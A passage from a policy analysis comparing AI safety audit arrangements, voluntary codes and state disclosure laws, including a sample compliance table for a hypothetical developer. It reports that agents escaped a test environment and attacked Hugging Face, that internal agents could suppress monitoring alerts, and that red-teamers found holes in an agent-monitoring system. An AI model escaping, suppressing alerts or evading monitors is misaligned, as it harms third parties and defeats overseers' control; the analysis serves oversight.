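Not all of Anthropic's evaluators have this freedom, because the company is creating three tiers:

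- **First tier:** evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- **Second tier:** evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
- **Third tier:** evaluators have similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR is the only one so far.

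In the first tier, Anthropic can still block a finding that it would have to let METR publish. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review.

Anthropic chose METR but doesn't pay it. METR takes no money from AI companies and gets its funding from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR therefore has no fee to lose, though it could still worry about losing access.

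According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly right, because Anthropic invited METR, while banks can't refuse their examiners. METR can also tell the public more than bank examiners can, since examiners' reports are generally confidential.

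METR has the right to publish but no legal duty to. It says its report will describe the scope of its work and any limits on its access, so readers should be able to see which questions it couldn't investigate. It has also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. A review of a company's own report is useful but narrower than an investigation in which the evaluator chooses the questions.

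An earlier METR project gave companies more control over the evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that began in February 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and see private information about how they monitored AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company before publishing a joint one. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* explains that the companies had no editorial control but could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed. A company could therefore withhold awkward evidence without showing that it belonged to a narrow category.

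OpenAI promised to introduce an approach similar to Anthropic's, but it hadn't presented a plan by mid-October. It has given outsiders some access. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

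It isn't clear how much freedom OpenAI's future evaluators will have. NDTV cites Reuters reporting that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

### Independent verification organisations

Some proposals would have governments accredit private organisations, called independent verification organisations, to check AI developers, much as they might license laboratories. A developer therefore couldn't hire just anyone to check it.

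*Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that government officials test models and inspect each developer's safety practices. They would check whether the developer followed its safety framework and whether the framework was good enough. Accredited private organisations might later help, but only the government could impose binding consequences.

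This proposal fills a gap left by auditors who check only compliance. If Damson's framework required almost nothing, such an auditor would have to give Damson a good report, but an official who also judged the framework could object.

Accreditation would keep out unqualified auditors, but it wouldn't necessarily remove the conflict of interest. If developers could choose among ten accredited organisations, the most lenient one might get the most customers. The government could avoid this by assigning the auditors itself, as Gujarat now does. It would also have to require the findings to be published, because accreditation shows only that an organisation can do an audit.

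### Illinois's compulsory audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* in July 2026. From 2028, the act will require a yearly independent audit of any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The law tries to limit the resulting conflict of interest by barring either side from having a financial interest in the other and by prohibiting payment that depends on the audit's result. But a developer can still hire a different auditor the following year. Whether Accenture could audit Anthropic under this law might depend on how the two companies structure their joint investment.

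The auditor must get all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's public documents. However, the developer can make the auditor read them on site and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions could prevent leaks but also make it harder for an auditor to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's section on safety frameworks, including the requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. It must describe any material deviations, the reasons for them and the auditor's methods, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

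Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can do so safely.

If Damson broke a promise in its framework, it would therefore have to publish the auditor's account of the failure on its own website, unless one of the exceptions applied. This could bring disclosure close to level 4. But the audits wouldn't automatically produce a level 3 comparison, because each company writes its own framework.

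Redactions may be the law's weakest point. The state also receives the redacted copy, and officials who ask for access to the report get it subject to redactions. The auditor knows what is missing, but the law gives it no explicit right to challenge a redaction in public, whereas METR can do so at Anthropic.

TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that the law would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The objection is fair when auditors must judge whether a company's controls are adequate, but less convincing when they only have to check whether the company published a report on time or ran a test that its framework required.

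Illinois's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). For a company large enough to need an audit, a first penalty would be less than 0.2% of yearly revenue, so publicity may worry these companies more than the fine.

### The Long-Term Stock Exchange proposal

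A stock exchange can also require audits as a condition of listing a company's shares. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange for companies that commit to long-term goals, has filed proposed AI safety standards with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The standards would require a yearly independent examination and public reporting on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026).

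An "independent" examiner could be one the company hires or one the exchange assigns, and the Gujarat results suggest it matters a great deal who appoints the examiner.

The proposal's reach may be small. CFO Brew's *The stock exchange that asked the SEC for quarterly reporting changes* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the exchange had only three listed companies, Asana, ThredUp and Bladex, all of which were also listed on a major exchange. An AI developer could avoid the standards by listing elsewhere. But it could also add a second listing on this exchange, as those three companies did, to show investors that it accepts stricter scrutiny.

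The table compares who would do each audit and what the public could expect from it.

| Arrangement | Outside auditor | What the public must get |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | One that each company hires | Nothing |
| Anthropic's top tier | METR, at Anthropic's invitation | Nothing by law, but METR can publish without approval |
| OpenAI's promised access | Evaluators that OpenAI chooses | No plan presented by mid-October 2026 |
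| ARI's proposal | The government, perhaps later with organisations it accredits | Accreditation alone would guarantee nothing |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | One that the developer hires, with no financial interest on either side | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days |
| Long-Term Stock Exchange proposal | An independent examiner | Public reporting on risk policies and safeguards |

### Whether a public opinion can leave out the secrets

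The reasons for keeping biological test details and nuclear inspection reports private also apply to parts of an AI audit. Anthropic argues that deep access for evaluators can still inform the public, because evaluators can study the secret evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

In financial audits, investors can read the auditor's opinion on a company's accounts without seeing the auditor's working papers. The Korea Times article proposes AI safety rules modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made managers assess their financial controls and required many public companies to have an auditor verify them.

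METR has shown that an outside reviewer can use an AI developer's confidential material and still publish its findings. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR used a version of the report with five passages that the public couldn't see, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. In the published review, it tried to mark each place where this private evidence had influenced its opinion, so that readers would know which conclusions depended on evidence they couldn't check.

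A person familiar with the talks between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property may also be relevant to a model's risks. If an auditor concludes that a safeguard works because of a secret feature of the model's design, the public has to trust the auditor. That trust is easier to justify when the company neither chose nor paid the auditor.

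Publishing an opinion too early can also be dangerous. A statement that Cedar's protection against biological misuse doesn't work could attract attackers before Cedar has fixed it. This is a reason to give Cedar a fixed period for repairs before the auditor publishes, and perhaps a longer one for a serious flaw.

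## What a code would have to publish to be informative

An informative code would publish whether each member had kept each promise by a fixed date. None of the main AI codes does this. Most of the necessary features would take few resources, but companies have some good reasons to resist them. The new state laws on AI safety disclosure don't supply the missing information.

### Seven features and their costs

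Promises have to be precise enough for someone to judge whether members kept them. The White House accord calls for "robust internal controls" so that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. A more precise promise might be: "If a model under test reaches the open internet without permission, our staff will detect it within 24 hours." OpenAI would have missed that target in July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

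Better wording can also settle which models a promise covers. The first companies to accept the 2023 White House commitments made promises about models more powerful than the industry frontier. Wang and colleagues note that when eight more joined that September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Under the new wording, Cedar couldn't avoid reporting on its best model just because Alder had released a better one. Precise promises take more work, because members must negotiate each one and revise it as models change. For example, a 24-hour target would be of little use if agents could do serious damage in an hour.

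A single reporting format would prevent Birch from writing about its culture while Alder lists its tests. The Hiroshima questionnaire already has common questions, but a code also needs answers, such as counts and dates, that leave little room for differences in wording. A standard form can miss a risk that only one company has, so it should include space for free text.

Every member should answer every item with "met", "not met", "not assessed" or "not applicable". In the earlier example about insider threats, 42 of the 82 companies that scored zero had kept their promise. If the code required an answer, those 42 could write "met" without describing their defences. The other 40 would have to admit the shortfall, lie or claim that nobody had assessed it. To make it harder for members to hide a shortfall behind "not assessed", the code could require a reason and a date for the assessment.

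Fixed dates would stop a company from postponing its answer indefinitely. Wang and colleagues suggest a public report six months after signing, which for the White House accord would be 29 March 2027. Yearly reports after that would come too late for some models, so the code could also require a report with each major release, though companies might rush these.

The code also needs a register of breaches, corrections and departures. Without one, FedScoop had to ask companies one by one whether they still stood by their 2023 pledges. A register would show the date a company left and whether it had unresolved shortfalls. It would also show corrections, which makes admitting a mistake less damaging for a company. Somebody would have to hear disputes before publication, which takes staff and money.

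Someone other than the member should publish the results. Otherwise a company can leave out an unfavorable result or put it where few people will look. The publisher could be a university or a public office, and it would need enough independent funding to withstand a complaint from a large member. It would also face some risk of a defamation claim.

Finally, nobody should be able to alter the record unnoticed. Wang and colleagues found that companies often remove documents from their websites or place them several layers deep. The publisher could keep every dated version and deposit a hash of each one with an outside archive. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even a comma produces a different string, so anyone with the original hash can detect an edit. This costs almost nothing, but it also keeps honest mistakes on the record permanently. If a dangerous detail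 is published by mistake, the publisher should be able to remove it and leave a dated note.

### A sample page for one company

Suppose Damson were a seventh signatory of the White House accord and had accepted the same five dated commitments. Suppose also that an independent publisher and the signatories had agreed on a test for each commitment before the first deadline. Damson's page might look like this on 1 March 2027. The last row is a promise from the original accord, which set no date for it.

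| Promise | Agreed test | Due | Entry | Evidence and next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal safety team | Named head and full-time staff | 31 December 2026 | Met | Publisher saw a staff list dated 14 December |
| Hire an external auditor | Signed contract | 31 December 2026 | Not met | Damson signed a contract on 19 January |
| Announce a roadmap for technical controls | Public document with a date for each control | 31 December 2026 | Met | Published 30 December; on 11 February Damson moved two of nine controls from June to September |
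| Have minimum internal standards in place | Approved standards for each risk the accord names | 31 January 2027 | Not assessed | Damson says it has them; publisher will read them by 15 March |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Minutes of the meeting | 31 January 2027 | Not met | Damson has scheduled it for 9 March |
| Have the auditor assess whether controls work | Auditor's signed opinion | None in the accord | Not assessed | Damson's contract requires an opinion by 30 June |

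The table shows that Damson missed two deadlines and has already delayed part of its roadmap, and that no outsider has yet established whether its controls work. A list of signatories would show only that Damson had signed. Damson might also truthfully write in a February blog post that it had "built a dedicated safety team, engaged an independent auditor and published a detailed roadmap", and most readers would assume that it was on schedule.

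The agreed tests prevent some arguments about whether a company kept its promise. In the White House statement that CNA quotes, the companies promise only that they "will aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January. Without an agreed test, Damson could say it had kept its promise because it had aimed to hold the meeting. It gave up that defence by agreeing beforehand that the test was a set of minutes.

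The publisher shouldn't reduce the page to a score such as "two out of five". Signing a contract 19 days late is much less serious than having controls that don't work, but both would lower the score by the same amount. Readers could learn more by comparing Damson's page with those of the other six companies. If all seven missed the board meeting, the deadline was probably unrealistic. If only Damson missed it, investors might want to ask its directors why.

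### Objections to publication

Companies have good reasons to protect details that would help attackers or competitors. xAI sued California over a law that makes developers reveal information about their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). But Damson's page contains no training data or test results. Wang and colleagues argue that companies can probably disclose somewhat more about their conduct without harming their security, finances or reputation.

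Even a summary can reveal sensitive information. Thieves could use a "not met" beside a promise to protect model weights to choose which company to attack. The publisher could delay that entry while Damson fixes the problem, but it would have to delay the same entry for every member, because a gap on Damson's page alone would reveal the weakness. The delay would also need a limit, perhaps six months, or a company could keep a shortfall secret by never fixing it. After the delay, the Frontier Model Forum's proposed tiers could protect the technical details.

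Companies may also refuse to join, or promise less. Delays and summaries do little to prevent this if a company doesn't want outsiders to know its record. The publisher could list the frontier developers that haven't joined, and print the wording of each promise beside the result. Readers could then see that Alder had narrowly missed a demanding target while Damson had met an easy one. The list might shame some companies into joining, but others would stay out. Only a law can cover a new developer that becomes important after the accord and never signs it, a related problem that the Cato Institute raises.

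Members could also game the measures. Damson might test every model for only five minutes, or call a new model an "update" so that it doesn't count. Publishing the number of releases and the hours spent on each test would make these tricks easier to notice, and random checks would make them riskier. Tiered publication helps because a company can't train its model to pass a test whose questions it has never seen, but keeping the questions secret also stops the public from judging their quality. The publisher would have to replace measures that stopped being useful, which would make it harder to compare one year with the next.

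The fear of lawsuits is reasonable, and a cautious lawyer might conclude that publishing less is safer. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He used some of OpenAI's disclosures against it, including its October report that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had published technical and independent reports and that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

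But silence carries legal risks too. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's lack of transparency hides the full extent of its violations. He accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Four non-profits have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, citing reports that several developers were investigating incidents of AI agents acting without human control (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)).

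Delayed publication gives little protection from lawsuits, because courts can order companies to hand over unpublished records. Legislators could instead reduce penalties for shortfalls that a company reports and fixes itself. This would encourage honesty but also give companies less reason to avoid some violations.

Small developers would find reporting harder than Google would. A code could require fewer items and less frequent reports from them, but it shouldn't exempt them from promises about dangerous capabilities, since a small company can build a dangerous model. The Cato Institute points out that smaller companies had no say in the accord, although the accord may shape rules that later apply to them. Giving them a vote on the reporting form would partly address that complaint.

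### What California and New York make public

Two state laws make some of the industry's voluntary promises compulsory. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and place most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which should make unannounced revisions rarer.

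The table compares the laws, using the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| What a large developer must publish | Its framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises risk assessments and their results | The same |
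| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident to the state | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Public access to incident reports | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law |
| Reports on risks from models used inside the company | Confidential | Confidential |
| What the state must publish about incidents | Anonymised, combined information each year from 2027 | Anonymised, combined information each year from 2028 |
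| Named companies on a state list | None required | Large developers that have filed a disclosure statement |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

With each new model, a developer must summarise the steps it took to fulfil its framework's requirements, but neither law requires it to state plainly whether it followed the framework. It could omit steps it skipped, unless the omission made the report materially misleading, which both laws forbid. The companies' reports are therefore at level 2, and the states' incident reports are at level 1.

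The laws also define a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might therefore not qualify, even if hundreds of agents took part.

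In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act may add publication requirements, including for information after an incident. It will also review companies' frameworks with a new research centre at Binghamton University, according to The Paypers (2026). California officials still have to work out how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*.

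The most prominent allegations against developers rely mainly on older laws. The caption of Bonta's complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A separate class action over the same attack refers to SB 53 but accuses OpenAI of violating a computer fraud law, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI broke any of these laws. The RAISE Act isn't in force yet, so nobody can have broken it.

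Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the penalty for 80 would be only $200,000, though the court could count violations differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, which could cost the company far more.

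### When a broken promise counts as deception

Federal law also prohibits deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) generally considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The commission has used this law against companies that falsely claimed to belong to the Safe Harbor privacy scheme, and some commentators argue that it could also use it against AI developers that break public promises.

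This would work best for statements of fact. If Damson falsely announced that it had hired an auditor, the FTC could check the announcement against Damson's contracts. The FTC would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers, which would be easier if Damson had used it to sell its models to hospitals or banks. A promise to have "robust" controls would be a much weaker basis for a case, since Damson could find an expert to call them robust, and a promise to "aim" for a meeting would be weaker still.

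It isn't clear that the FTC wants this role. Duball notes that when Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse of frontier models, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. The Cato Institute asks whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action and which other penalties the government might use. It worries that leaving these questions open gives officials too much discretion.

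SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide a more direct way to challenge statements about safety frameworks. Both prohibit a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about whether it complies with its own framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general wouldn't have to show that a customer had relied on the statement. But the prohibition applies only if the company makes a statement, and it can often avoid making one.

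### What a code can add to these laws

A code could remove that option by requiring each member to enter "met" or "not met" for every promise in its framework. The states' laws don't require such a clear statement. But if Damson entered "met" when it knew this was false, it would risk a penalty under both states' laws, although the code itself has none.

Companies could also make the code's promises enforceable. Both laws require a developer's framework to cover how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If Damson's framework included a promise from the code, such as detecting escaped models within 24 hours, breaking that promise could violate state law. That risk might discourage Damson from including the promise, but readers could compare the framework with the code and see what Damson had left out.

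A code could also cover incidents below the legal threshold. Members could agree to publish, after a fixed period for repairs, a short account of every case in which a model got into another organisation's systems. For more serious incidents, they could publish redacted copies of the reports they send to the states. The exemptions from public records law don't prevent this, because they only limit what citizens can obtain from officials.
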